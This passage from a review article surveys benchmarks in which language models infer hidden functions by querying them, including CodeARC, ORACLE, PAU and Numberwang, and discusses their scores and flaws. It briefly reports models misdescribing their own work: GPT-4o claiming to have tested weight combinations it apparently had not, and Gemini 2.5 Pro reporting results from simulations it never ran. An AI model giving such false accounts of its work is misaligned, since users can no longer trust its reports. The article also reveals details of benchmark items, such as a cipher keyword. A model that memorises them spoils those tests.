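The queries also lost much of their value when passed to a different model. Llama-3.3-70B did about as well with GPT-4o's queries as with random examples, or slightly better, but it consistently did best with its own. If one agent reuses another's experiments, it should probably receive the reasoning as well as the results, though Geng and colleagues did not test whether that would help.

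### Overcomplication and overlooking

To see what went wrong with random examples, two human experts read 20 failed answers for each kind of function, all scoring below 2 out of 10. They found two common types of failure. In *overcomplication*, GPT-4o reads too much into the data and proposes a needlessly complex rule. In *overlooking*, it neglects the data or gives a vague answer.

| Function type | Overcomplication | Overlooking |
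|---|---|---|
| Programs | 17 of 20 | not reported |
| Languages | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Equations | not reported | 16 of 20 |

The remaining failure on languages fitted neither type.

GPT-4o described the program that returns the third element as sorting the list and returning the third smallest element. The experts classed this as overcomplication because the sorting is unnecessary. But the program returned 5 for the first example, [97, 53, 5, 33, 65, 62, 51], whose third smallest number is 51. GPT-4o had therefore also overlooked its data, so the two types of error are less distinct than the counts suggest.

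The scoring may also exaggerate overcomplication on programs. Half of the ten points are for simplicity. Under the judge's instructions, a completely wrong rule for a language gets none of these points, but a wrong rule for a program can still get them. A short but wrong program could therefore score well above 2 and be left out of the sample of failures, so the sample would contain mostly complicated programs.

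In one example of overlooking, the language consisted of strings that repeat a shorter string three times, such as ABABAB. GPT-4o described the strings as repeating patterns of A and B. This description includes the repetition but omits the requirement of three copies, so it would also allow ABAB.

The paper's example for equations is worse, because GPT-4o described work it probably had not done. The true weights were 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, with r = 0.4. GPT-4o answered 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, with r = 0.5, and wrote that it had tested various combinations and found a good fit. The paper prints six of the comparisons GPT-4o had seen. GPT-4o's equation gives the first pair of baskets utilities of about 46 and 53, so the second basket should win, but in the data the first one did. The equation gets the other five comparisons right, though in one of them the second basket has more of every good,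 so any weights would have worked.

On programs, where overcomplication was the main problem, querying helped less as the number of operations grew. On equations, where overlooking was more common, it helped more with the harder cases. It helped with languages at every level of difficulty.

### When descriptions and predictions disagree

In an appendix, Geng and colleagues also use what they call functional evaluation, which scores GPT-4o on its predictions for unseen inputs without asking it to state the rule. The main results use descriptive evaluation. On programs, the two scores followed the same trend as the functions became more complex. The trends diverged on equations with two to four goods, and between languages of medium difficulty, such as AⁿBⁿ, and harder ones, such as AⁿBⁿCⁿ.

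The form of the output probably explains some of this. It is hard to predict a whole list correctly without knowing the rule, but a guess about which of two baskets is better will be right half the time. GPT-4o's failed equation has all five parameters wrong and still gets five of the six printed comparisons right. The equation might be useful to someone who only needed to predict the buyer's choices, but it would badly mislead anyone who wanted to know which goods mattered most.

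### Other models and later work

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 also generally did better when they could query. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, showed some ability to keep learning from random examples but did not significantly outperform the others overall. Querying did not help GPT-4o on a fourth task, which was to work out the winning condition of a board game. For each query it had to invent a board position, choose a move and predict the result, and Geng and colleagues suspect this was too much to do at once.

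All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones are much better at the Bayesian part of the task. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave language models a list of eight invented protein classes, the exact probabilities linking them to six experiments, and a prior. The models chose experiments and updated their probabilities after each result. Without reasoning, their final probability for the true class was more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. With reasoning, the newer models computed almost exactly the right probabilities. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

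The protein task is easier than Geng and colleagues' list programs in one important way, because the model is given all the candidate rules and only has to weigh them. On the list programs, it must also think of the right rule. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) divided this work between a language model and ordinary software, using 250 list functions from Rule and colleagues. The model proposes several rules, each as a sentence and a Python program. The software runs the programs on the examples, which would have exposed the "third smallest" mistake, and gives more weight to rules that fit and have short descriptions. When a new example arrives, the model revises the candidates.

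The combined system, with only five proposals per example, predicted which functions people found difficult better than Rule and colleagues' learner did with 500,000. Piriyakulkij and colleagues report that language models alone could not solve these problems, but they deliberately used models without extended reasoning, so current reasoning models may be able to.

Running the candidates cannot identify the right one if it is never proposed. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) used a similar system in which Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed rules for sets of numbers. The system did not find the rule "one less than a prime" within 50 queries, even when the software chose the queries expected to be most informative. Chari and Pattanaik attribute this failure to the model almost never proposing such rules.

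## Recovering Python functions with counterexamples in CodeARC

The hidden functions in CodeARC are ordinary Python code that people wrote to solve programming exercises. The interpreter has to reproduce each one exactly in Python. It can query the function, as in the earlier suites, and it can also submit a program to a *counterexample oracle*, which compares the program with the hidden one and returns an input on which they differ. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) modelled the task on reverse engineering, where an engineer can run a program but can't see its source code.

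### Ten exemplars, twenty queries and two submissions

The suite has 1,114 functions from three published sets of coding problems: 78 from HumanEval+, 131 from MBPP+ and 905 from APPS. The first two contain mostly entry-level exercises, and the APPS problems are closer to those in programming competitions. The functions average 9.5 lines, and the longest has 74. Wei and colleagues kept only the code, not the problem statements.

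The interpreter starts with ten input-output examples, whose inputs GPT-4o wrote. It may see 30 input-output pairs in all, so it can make 20 queries of its own. It may also call the oracle twice, but the second call decides the result, so the interpreter can learn from at most one counterexample.

The paper prints one run in full. In the examples, the hidden function returns True for [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and False for [1, 2, 2, 4, 5]. The model used ten queries to test negative numbers, empty strings and similar cases, and concluded that the function checks whether all elements of a list are different. Its first program compared every pair of elements. The oracle rejected it with the counterexample [1, 2, 3, 4, [5, 6], [5, 6]], which makes the hidden function crash. The model inferred that the function probably converts its input to a set, which Python cannot do when an element is a list. Its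 second program converted the input to a set and passed.

Most people would have accepted the first program, and "checks whether all the elements are different" describes both versions well. CodeARC treats a crash as part of a function's behaviour, which suits reverse engineering, but some failures will involve inputs the function's author never considered.

### How the oracle looks for a difference

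Let f be the hidden function and g the submitted program. The oracle picks a set of test inputs, and g passes if f(x) = g(x) for every input x in the set. Otherwise, the interpreter receives an x for which f(x) ≠ g(x), along with the values of f(x) and g(x).

The inputs in a fixed test set are chosen before the interpreter has written anything, whereas the oracle chooses inputs using both the hidden function and the submission. Suppose the hidden function has a special case for values above 100, and the submission applies it to 100 as well. Fifty tests chosen in advance may not include exactly 100, but the oracle will try it because it can compare the two programs.

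CodeARC uses two existing tools for this search. Pynguin uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate test inputs that reach as many branches of a program as possible. *Mokav* (Etemadi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to look for inputs on which two programs give different outputs. The prompt contains both programs, a short description of each, and an input on which the outputs agree. The prompt also lists values that a variable takes in one program but never in the other, as a hint about where the programs diverge. The model proposes ten inputs, and Mokav runs both programs on them. If the outputs still match, Mokav adds feedback from one of these tests and prompts the model again, for up to ten rounds.

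In one example, two programs check whether three of four given numbers can form a triangle. Both print "TRIANGLE" for 4, 2, 1, 3. Mokav tried 5, 2, 1, 3, and one program printed "SEGMENT" while the other printed "SIGMENT".

Etemadi and colleagues tested the tools on 1,535 pairs of competition programs, each consisting of a programmer's last wrong submission and first correct one. Mokav found a difference in output for 81.7% of the pairs with GPT-3.5 and 85.5% with GPT-4o. Pynguin found one for only 4.9%, largely because it often failed to identify what kind of input the programs took. For 11.5% of the pairs, no version of Mokav found a difference. In one of these pairs, the programs differed only in that one computed int(n / k) and the other n // k. For positive whole numbers, the two expressions agree until n reaches about 9 quadrillion (2⁵³), when ordinary division begins to produce rounding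 errors.

A pass therefore doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent, and no tool can determine equivalence in every case, because the problem is undecidable. A perfect equivalence checker could determine whether any given program P stops by comparing a function that immediately returns 0 with one that runs P and then returns 0. The two functions are equivalent exactly when P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether every program stops.

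The oracle is much stricter than the exemplars. The first programs from OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest model in the study, reproduced all ten exemplars on 67.6% of problems but passed the oracle on only 38.9%. Wei and colleagues did not compare the oracle with a fixed set of unseen tests, which would have caught some of the same errors.

### Scores, and what a function's name gives away

Wei and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from early 2025. They ran each model once with every function renamed "solution" and once with the real names, such as "is_palindrome". The table shows half of the models.

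| Model | Solved, generic name | Solved, real name | Pairs seen, generic name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.7% | 59.5% | 16.0 |
| o1-mini | 47.7% | 53.2% | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.3% | 49.8% | 20.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.8% | 39.0% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.7% | 37.8% | 25.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 26.7% | 38.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.8% | 29.2% | 28.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 15.4% | 20.0% | 25.7 |
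| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.7% | 19.3% | 28.6 |

The top three are reasoning models and needed fewer examples. QwQ-32B is also a reasoning model, but it did no better than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

In March 2026, the leaderboard that Wei and colleagues maintain still listed only the original 18 models, and nobody appears to have published a CodeARC score for a newer frontier model. The published scores may be somewhat too high, because the oracle misses some errors. If it missed 18.3% of wrong programs, as Mokav did with GPT-3.5, and judged each problem once, a score of 52.7% would mean that only about 42% of the programs were correct. The overestimate is probably smaller than this, because a wrong guess at a hidden function usually differs from it more than a programmer's last failed attempt differs from the corrected version.

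Giving the models the real function name raised every model's score, by between 4.6 and 13.4 percentage points. One reason is that a name describes the function, so an interpreter given "is_palindrome" needs only a few examples to confirm what the function does. The name may also help a model recall a published solution from its training data. The original problem sets have been public since 2021, and the models were very likely trained on many of the solutions. Both effects raise the score, so the comparison can't separate them.

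Hiding the name doesn't rule out recall either. Wei and colleagues argue that without a problem statement, there is no text to trigger a memorised answer, but the examples could trigger one too. A function that turns 1994 into "MCMXCIV" is easy to recognise, and a model can then write out the usual program for Roman numerals. This is easier than working out an unfamiliar rule.

Recall wasn't enough to solve the suite, because o3-mini failed on 40% of the functions even with their names. Testers could measure how much recall contributes by changing one rule in each function so that the published solution is wrong, but CodeARC has no such version. The scores without names are more relevant to interpretability, since a neuron has no name or published solution, but even these may overstate a model's ability.

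### Queries add little, and a counterexample adds more

Wei and colleagues also varied the number of pairs that o3-mini and o1-mini could see. With a limit of ten, the exemplars use up the budget and the interpreter cannot query. Averaged over the named and unnamed versions, o3-mini solved 51.3% of problems with 10 pairs, 53.8% with 20 and 56.1% with 30, so allowing 20 queries raised its score by less than five points. With the same limits, o1-mini solved 43.7%, 49.6% and 50.5%.

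The counterexample seems to have helped more. o3-mini's first program passed the oracle on 38.9% of the same problems, so the second attempt added about 17 percentage points, if the two figures come from comparable runs. Some of this gain came from fixing mistakes the model could have found by running its code, since nearly a third of the first programs failed on at least one of the ten exemplars.

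When CodeARC's oracle returns a counterexample, it gives the interpreter a test it failed to find. Wason's students would also have done much better if someone had told them that 1, 2, 3 obeyed the rule. Ashok, Thomason and May (2026) criticise CodeARC for this in *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs*, arguing that the oracle takes over the two things that models do worst, finding a revealing input and judging when to stop.

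Their own suite, PAU, has no oracle. The interpreter starts with two exemplars for each of 741 Python functions, which also come from published benchmarks. It queries the function until it is confident or reaches a limit, and then describes it in words. A language model scores the description from 1 to 5. Another model turns the description into code, and the software checks that code against the hidden function. Claude-4-Opus did best but scored 2 or lower on more than 45% of the functions. Being able to query did not significantly help most models, and it helped the others only slightly.

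Ashok and colleagues had an AI agent classify the failures of the three strongest models. The agent attributed 48.7% of the failures to insufficient exploration. In another 43.3%, the model stopped with a hypothesis that contradicted an example it had already seen. For instance, Claude-4-Opus saw that "ABC" gave False and still concluded that the function returns True for any string with a capital letter. The real function looks for a capital that follows a lowercase letter. Newer models do much better on simpler functions. When Ashok and colleagues ran Gemini-3-Pro on 80 of the list programs that Geng and colleagues used, it got a perfect score on 87.5% of them.

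Training on worked examples helped Llama-3.1-8B mainly when functions kept their real names. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the code of 5,405 new functions and had it act as an interpreter, choosing informative queries and explaining them before writing the program. They then trained Llama on these conversations without showing it the hidden code. Its score rose from 19.3% to 25.3% with real names, but only from 13.7% to 15.0% without them, a gain small enough on 1,114 problems that it could be due to chance. The training may have taught the model to use names better, with little effect on its ability to infer a rule from data.

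In PAU, Ashok and colleagues found that training on this kind of conversation did harm. One possible reason is that a teacher who knows the answer tends to choose queries that illustrate the rule, rather than the queries a real investigator needs, which could prove a guess wrong. Training worked better when a critic that knew the answer rewarded the interpreter for useful tests and for continuing when its hypothesis was wrong. After this training, the small model Qwen3-8B matched GPT-5-mini.

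### Choosing the query with the most expected information

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, let ordinary software choose the queries and decide when to stop. The language model only writes candidate programs. The software does Bayesian inference, like the learners in Geng and colleagues' study, in five steps:

1. The language model reads the examples and writes 64 programs that might fit them.
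2. The software runs the programs on a sample of 64 inputs, which a language model generated in advance, and groups together programs that give the same outputs on the whole sample.
3. Each group's weight is its share of the programs that fit all the examples so far.
4. The software queries the hidden function with the input from the sample that has the highest expected information gain, and discards every program that predicted a different answer.
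5. When one group has more than half the weight, the software submits a program from that group.

If too few programs remain, the model writes new ones using the longer list of examples. The software then adjusts their weights to reflect each program's probability under the original prompt, which keeps the prior the same.

Information gain is a reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the groups have weights wᵢ, the entropy in bits is −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ. It is 0 when one group has all the weight and 2 when four groups share it equally. Every program in a group gives the same output for each input in the sample, so the expected gain from a query equals the entropy of the predicted answers, and the best query is the one for which this entropy is highest.

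Suppose the only example so far is that [3, 1, 2] gives 3, the programs that fit it form four groups, and the sample has just three inputs.

| Candidate rule | Weight | Output for [5, 2, 4] | Output for [2, 7, 1, 1] | Output for [4, 9, 5, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest element | 0.4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| First element | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Length of the list | 0.2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of the last two elements | 0.1 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
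| **Expected gain in bits** | | 1.16 | 1.52 | 1.00 |

The software queries [2, 7, 1, 1]. An answer of 7 leaves only "largest element", and an answer of 4 leaves only "length of the list". An answer of 2 leaves two groups, whose weights become 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for "first element" and 0.25 for "sum of the last two elements". Since 0.75 is more than half, the software stops and submits "first element". This submission is wrong if the hidden function adds the last two elements, and a query of [5, 2, 4] would have revealed the error.

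Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of queries. Suppose that at every step, even the most probable answer has a probability of at most 2^(−γ), so that any answer provides at least γ bits. Each answer then multiplies the correct group's weight by at least 2^γ. If that group starts with weight w, no greater than one half, the number of queries T satisfies

T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2w))⌋ + 1,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With one bit per answer, a correct group that starts with a thousandth of the weight needs at most nine queries. In words, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of how implausible the correct rule seemed at first.

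The bound applies to when the software will stop and doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The software submits a program from a wrong group exactly when some group that started with more weight than the correct one fits every answer. The theorem also assumes exact weights, while the real method estimates them from 64 programs.

Even the correct group can contain programs that fail the oracle, because they only have to match the hidden function on the sample. With 95% confidence, a program with prior probability p that matches on N random inputs is wrong on at most (ln(1/p) + ln 20)/N of similar inputs. For p = 1/1000 and N = 64, this is about 15%. A larger sample lowers this bound but splits the programs into more groups, so the software selects the correct group less often.

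### Better scores from an overconfident prior

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC's unnamed functions with six fairly small open models. The table gives the results with ten exemplars.

| Model | CodeARC's agent | Chan and Cotterell's method |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 29.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.6% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.5% | 17.6% |
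| Ministral-8B | 26.4% | 22.6% |

The largest gain was 22 points, for Olmo3-7B. The comparison favours CodeARC's agent in one respect, because the agent could still see a counterexample, while the new method submitted only once. But the new method runs about 110 candidate programs per problem, and the agent cannot run any. Small differences between studies mean little here, since Wei and colleagues had reported 4.8% for the same agent with Llama-3.2-3B.

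Much of the gain comes from writing many programs and discarding those that don't fit. Starting from one example, Olmo3-7B solved about 6% of problems as an agent. The software solved 16% without any queries by taking 112 of the model's programs, keeping those that fit the example, and submitting one from the largest group. The full method solved 24%.

Ministral-8B did worse with the method whether it started from one exemplar or ten. In 40% of its runs with one exemplar, none of its programs fit all the answers. This can't fully explain the worse results, because the Llama models had similar trouble and still improved.

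The rule for choosing queries had little effect on accuracy. Picking inputs at random changed the score by less than two points for every model and used about one extra pair. A few queries of almost any kind are usually enough to find a correct program if the model writes one, but no choice of query can help if it never does, as Chari and Pattanaik found with "one less than a prime".

The other main cause of failure is that the language models are overconfident. In all six, the group with the most weight at the start was correct far less often than its weight implied. The software should stop only when its answer is more likely right than wrong, but with one exemplar, the programs it stopped on were correct 28% to 48% of the time, depending on the model. Some of these errors arose on inputs unlike those in the sample, and the prior did not cause those. Chan and Cotterell add that CodeARC's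 functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the same prior might be better calibrated for other targets.

On average, runs that ended with an answer used fewer than three of the 30 available pairs, counting the exemplar, so a stricter stopping rule could use many more queries. Such a rule would help when a wrong group has 60% of the weight, but much less when nearly all the sampled programs make the same mistake.

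## Predicting the outputs of six kinds of hidden system in ORACLE

In ORACLE, the interpreter mostly has to predict what a hidden system will return for new inputs, rather than write a program as in CodeARC or a description as in PAU. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models on 96 systems of six kinds, and rated 51 of the systems easy and 45 hard.

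| Kind of system | Easy | Hard | What one turn reveals | What the model must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 11 | 6 | Variables at a chosen point in the program | A variable's value for a new input |
| Boolean circuit | 5 | 10 | The output of every gate | Every gate's output for a new input |
| Mechanical system | 13 | 8 | Each object's position at a chosen time | Positions at other times |
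| Cipher | 11 | 9 | The encrypted form of a chosen text | The encrypted form of a new text |
| Puzzle | 5 | 6 | Feedback on a guess | The hidden answer |
| Game opponent | 6 | 6 | A whole practice game | Moves in a scored game |

Puzzles and game opponents are less relevant to describing functions. In Wordle, for example, the rule is known and the model has to find a word. ORACLE never scores a description, though the model answers in code for three mechanical systems that have no exact formula. The model gets feedback on whether each test answer was right, so it can keep learning during the test.

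### One cipher from exploration to test

One of the easy systems is a variant of Bacon's cipher. It replaces each letter with a five-digit binary number, written with x for 0 and y for 1. The letters a to m become 0 to 12, so "a" gives "xxxxx" and "b" gives "xxxxy". The letters n to z become 19 to 31. Capital letters follow the same rule but produce capital Xs and Ys, and the cipher drops spaces.

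Gemini 2.5 Pro had 20 turns and used them to query the letters a to t, one at a time. It identified the binary code after two letters and noted the jump at n. It repeatedly wrote in its notes that it would try a capital letter, a space and a longer text, but never did. The first test item was "Diversity is key", and the model got every item wrong. One query containing the whole alphabet in lower and upper case would have revealed all 52 codes.

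All 19 models scored zero on this cipher, with both 10 and 20 turns. The answer key is probably sound, because Yin and colleagues report that people solved all the easy ciphers. Part of the difficulty may be writing out the answer, since "Diversity is key" becomes 70 characters and one mistake makes the whole item wrong. Gemini's rule for small letters was correct. With that rule written down, a judge in FIND's unit test would easily have picked the right example, but Gemini still scored zero on the cipher in ORACLE.

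### Access to intermediate values

In the algorithm and circuit tasks, the model sees values from inside the system as well as the final output. This is closer to how researchers study a real network, but unlike Khan and colleagues' agents, the model can't change these values to see what happens.

Algorithms have numbered checkpoints. The model uses one turn to set the input and another to read the variables at a checkpoint, and it can choose which pass through a loop to inspect. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro entered the list [10, 20, 30] and saw that the variable p held 30, the last element. It guessed that the program was quicksort, which sorts a list by repeatedly splitting it around a chosen element, and later checkpoints confirmed this. It then answered every test item correctly. It could not have distinguished quicksort from other sorting methods if it had seen only the sorted list.

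The guess also depended on Gemini already knowing quicksort. Yin and colleagues say models did fairly well on this task because they recognised famous algorithms from a few observations. Two of the 17 programs are arbitrary arithmetic that no model could recognise. With 20 turns, o3 solved the easier one completely but scored 34% on the harder one, its lowest score on any hard algorithm. But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning scored 77% on that harder program, higher than on any other hard algorithm.

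The benefit of seeing intermediate values is clearest in circuits. One circuit has eight input wires and seven AND gates arranged in a tree, so the last gate returns 1 only when all eight wires are 1. A model that saw only that gate's output would get 0 for 255 of the 256 possible inputs. With all seven gates visible, the model can set every wire to 1 and then switch off one wire at a time to see which gates depend on it, which takes nine queries in total. Although the circuit is rated hard, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% on it with 10 turns.

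Another circuit, rated easy, has only four wires, so it has 16 possible inputs. The test uses ten of them, which are supposed to be new to the model. But a model that has tried ten different inputs must have seen at least four of the test inputs, and 20 turns are enough to try all 16. With 20 turns, 13 of the 19 models scored 100%, but they may have just repeated outputs they had already seen.

### Language models that write and debug the systems

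To add a system to ORACLE, a researcher describes it in ordinary language, and three language models then write and check the code. The first writes it. The second acts as the model under test, making queries and answering test items. The third compares the record of this trial run, along with any error messages, with the description. It either approves the code or lists the faults and rewrites it, and the cycle repeats until it approves. Language models also wrote the test items, though people had to rewrite some.

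The trial run can expose faults that are easy to miss in the code. One description specified a "random circuit", and the first model wrote a program that built a new circuit for every query. During the trial, the input 0001 produced 11011111 in one turn and 11111001 in another. The third model detected the contradiction, and the new code built the circuit only once.

Another example, which Yin and colleagues also present as a successful repair, actually made the system worse. It is a conical pendulum, a weight that moves in a horizontal circle on a string of length L = 5 metres, at an angle θ = 30° to the vertical. With gravity g = 10, its angular speed should be

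ω = √(g / (L cos θ)),

which gives one circle every 4.1 seconds. The first program used √(g cos θ / L), which gives 4.8 seconds. The "corrected" program used √(g tan θ / L), which gives 5.8.

The faulty code still defines a ground truth. But if this version is in the suite, a model that recognises the pendulum and uses physics to calculate its speed will be wrong, while one that only fits a circle to the data can be right. Yin and colleagues report that five of more than 110 generated systems were wrong, mostly ciphers and mechanical systems. They appear to count the pendulum as correct, so the true number may be higher.

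### The minimum number of queries

Yin and colleagues also estimate how few queries could identify each kind of system. They start from the limit of kⁿ rules for n queries with k possible outputs each, which means that finding one rule among H takes at least

log₂ H / log₂ k

queries, rounded up.

For circuits, the paper counts the ways to wire the gates. Gate i can take its inputs from n wires and i − 1 earlier gates, so it has s = n + i − 1 possible sources. An AND or OR gate uses two of them and a NOT gate uses one, which gives 2 × s(s − 1)/2 + s = s² possibilities. A circuit with four wires and eight gates can therefore be wired in (4 × 5 × … × 11)² ways, or about 4.4 × 10¹³. Identifying one of these takes about 45 bits, and each query returns eight bits, so the formula gives a minimum of six queries. The paper rounds the count to 10¹² and gets five. The real minimum may be lower, because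 many differently wired circuits give the same outputs for every input and don't need to be told apart.

Ciphers need very few queries if the interpreter already suspects the right type. One query containing every letter reveals any cipher that always replaces a given letter with the same substitute. The Vigenère cipher shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword, and the paper's estimate for it is two or three queries. One query would be enough to reveal the keyword in ORACLE's version, which is MEMORY. The keyword letter "A" stands for a shift of zero, so an input of 18 As returns MEMORYMEMORYMEMORY.

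In the worst case, a learner needs at least as many queries as the number of examples a teacher who knows the rule would have to show. The paper claims the reverse, that a learner never needs more. For example, if a function returns yes for exactly one of 100 words, a teacher can identify the function by showing that word, but an unlucky learner needs 99 queries.

The theory also casts doubt on one of the published scores. In an easy puzzle, the model must find the one heavy coin among 100, using a scale that reports only "balance" or "imbalance" and gives a false answer exactly once in every ten weighings. Each coin is compatible with ten sequences of answers, one for each position of the false answer. Identifying the coin therefore requires 1,000 different sequences, and ten weighings can produce only 1,024, which leaves almost no room for a wasted weighing. Yet o3 and o4-mini found the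 coin in all six tests with 10 turns, so either they searched almost perfectly or the scale was easier than described.

To measure efficiency, Yin and colleagues propose dividing the minimum number of queries by the number of turns a model used, with a score of 0 if it gets any test item wrong. But ORACLE instructs models to keep querying until their turns run out, so with 10 turns, every model that solves a cipher that needs only one query would score 0.1, however early it found the rule. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, let the model decide when to submit its answer, which makes efficiency easier to measure.

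### Results with 10 and 20 turns

The 19 models had all passed a short qualifying test, which 13 others failed. o3 ranked first on five of the six kinds of system with 10 turns and on four with 20. These are its average scores:

| Kind of system | Easy, 10 turns | Easy, 20 turns | Hard, 10 turns | Hard, 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 74% | 91% | 52% | 75% |
| Circuit | 64% | 84% | 24% | 47% |
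| Mechanical system | 60% | 65% | 44% | 38% |
| Cipher | 26% | 51% | 15% | 6% |
| Puzzle | 83% | 97% | 36% | 67% |
| Game opponent | 79% | 83% | 44% | 55% |

For game opponents, the two settings allow one and two practice games instead of 10 and 20 turns. For the other kinds, the 20-turn setting also gives the model two attempts at each test item, so not all of the improvement comes from extra queries.

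The designers labelled each system's difficulty, but the labels did not always match the models' performance, as with the "hard" AND tree and the "easy" Bacon cipher. Scores also vary widely between runs. On easy ciphers with 10 turns, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17% in the main results and 31% in a follow-up experiment. Both o3 and o4-mini solved every Vigenère test item in one of the two main settings and none in the other. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they did no statistical analysis, so small differences between models mean little.

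These scores are also for old models, from runs in July and August 2025. The version of the paper presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, adds no newer results, and nobody else appears to have published any. Newer models would probably do much better, since on *BBQ-Bench*, a similar but smaller suite, Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.5% and recent models outperformed the human participants.

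People did better than the best 2025 models on most kinds of system in ORACLE. With 10 turns, they scored 100% on the easy ciphers, while the best model scored 64%. The participants were students of mathematics, physics and computer science, and for some kinds of system they tried only two to five examples. The human results are not entirely consistent, since the paper reports that people needed about 15 turns for a puzzle with four hidden words, but also that they solved all the hard puzzles with 10.

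### Is poor planning to blame?

Yin and colleagues conclude that the models' main weakness is planning their exploration. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini to make all ten queries on circuits and ciphers before seeing any answers. The models did about as well as when they saw each answer immediately, which suggests that they were not using the answers to choose better queries. Telling models to explore efficiently and reflect on earlier feedback didn't consistently help. Extended reasoning usually helped, and it raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score on easy mechanical systems by 27 percentage points.

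More turns helped most where a model could make progress by working through the possibilities in order. On easy circuits, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30% with 5 turns, 54% with 10, 84% with 20 and 88% with 30. On easy ciphers, the corresponding scores were 24%, 17%, 26% and 56%. Yin and colleagues compare the jump at 30 turns to an "aha moment" but do not explain it. It may occur because a model that queries one letter at a time needs 26 turns to cover the alphabet.

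Some failures had causes other than poor planning. On one mechanical system, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simple harmonic motion, the regular back-and-forth movement of a weight on a spring, but miscalculated the positions. A written description could have distinguished this kind of error from a misunderstanding of the system, which predictions can't do.

The comparison with delayed answers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because good queries for these systems often don't depend on earlier answers. One circuit has eight wires and works out, after each wire, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Each step combines the previous result with the next wire and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In the run that the paper prints, o4-mini saw every answer immediately. It tried all zeros, then each wire on its own, and only once switched on two wires together. From the third wire onwards,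 it therefore never saw what happens when the previous result and the next wire are both 1, and it scored zero. The inputs 00000000, 10000000, 11111111 and 01111111 would have shown every combination at every step, and a model could choose all four before seeing any output.

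## Function Deduction, Numberwang and BBQ-Bench, three small suites

Three smaller suites give a task like ORACLE's but use much simpler functions. OpenAI built Function Deduction, and small groups of researchers posted Numberwang and BBQ-Bench on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The published scores come from few functions and runs, but the functions are simple enough that a reader can work out by hand what an interpreter could have learned from each query.

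### Hidden rules about numbers

Each problem in Function Deduction hides a function that turns one whole number into another, and the interpreter has 20 turns to work it out. In the standard mode, the interpreter gets partial feedback on its answers, so it can keep the parts that were right and guess the rest again without finding the rule. The hard mode omits this feedback, which makes trial and error less useful.

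One of the suite's authors later recalled that he could solve about 95% of the standard problems within five minutes each, and that GPT-4 solved about half. He remembered o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solving about 99% in both standard and hard modes, and guessed that he would have solved 70% in hard mode. These are one person's rough memories, but they suggest that simple numeric functions were no longer much of a test by late 2024.

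The same o1-preview found only three of the ten rules in *Numberwang*, a pilot study that eggsyntax and colleagues posted in early 2025. The study extends Wason's experiment from one rule to ten. The easiest is Wason's rule, that the numbers must increase. Another requires the list to contain an odd number of odd numbers, and another requires each number to be the first non-zero digit of the result of dividing the previous number by 17. The model starts with three lists that follow the rule. For up to 19 rounds, it proposes five more lists per round and is told which ones follow the rule. It then gives one final answer.

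The researchers tested 11 models, which found 11% of the rules on average. Four models found none, five found one, and Claude 3.6 Sonnet did best with four. Sonnet found three on each of two reruns. The researchers had developed the prompt mostly with Sonnet, which also decided whether each list satisfied the rule and judged the final answers, under instructions to be fairly lenient. About a quarter of all attempts failed only because the model, usually a small one, did not give its answer in the required format.

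Apart from these formatting errors, models failed mainly because they did not try hard enough to disprove their own hypotheses, although the prompt told them to. In one task that o1-preview failed, the rule was that the number of elements must be prime, and the three starting lists had five, three and seven elements. Of the first 15 lists that o1-preview proposed, 11 had three elements, three had one and one was empty. It varied the numbers in the lists, trying multiples, primes, negatives and duplicates, and concluded that a list needs at least two elements, all between −99 and 99. A single list of four such numbers would have disproved this.

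### Twenty functions in BBQ-Bench

BBQ-Bench, by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, contains ten numeric and ten string functions. The numeric functions include one that tests whether a number is prime, one that adds up a number's digits, and one that classifies a triangle as acute, right or obtuse from the coordinates of its corners. The string functions include one that moves every letter ten places forward in the alphabet and one that counts the letters that come later in the alphabet than their neighbours. If a function rarely returns a positive result, the model receives some examples at the start.

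Each round has three steps:

1. The model sends a batch of queries, which is larger for harder functions.
2. It writes its observations, hypotheses and plans in a scratchpad of at most 300 words.
3. It predicts the function's outputs for a set of test inputs.

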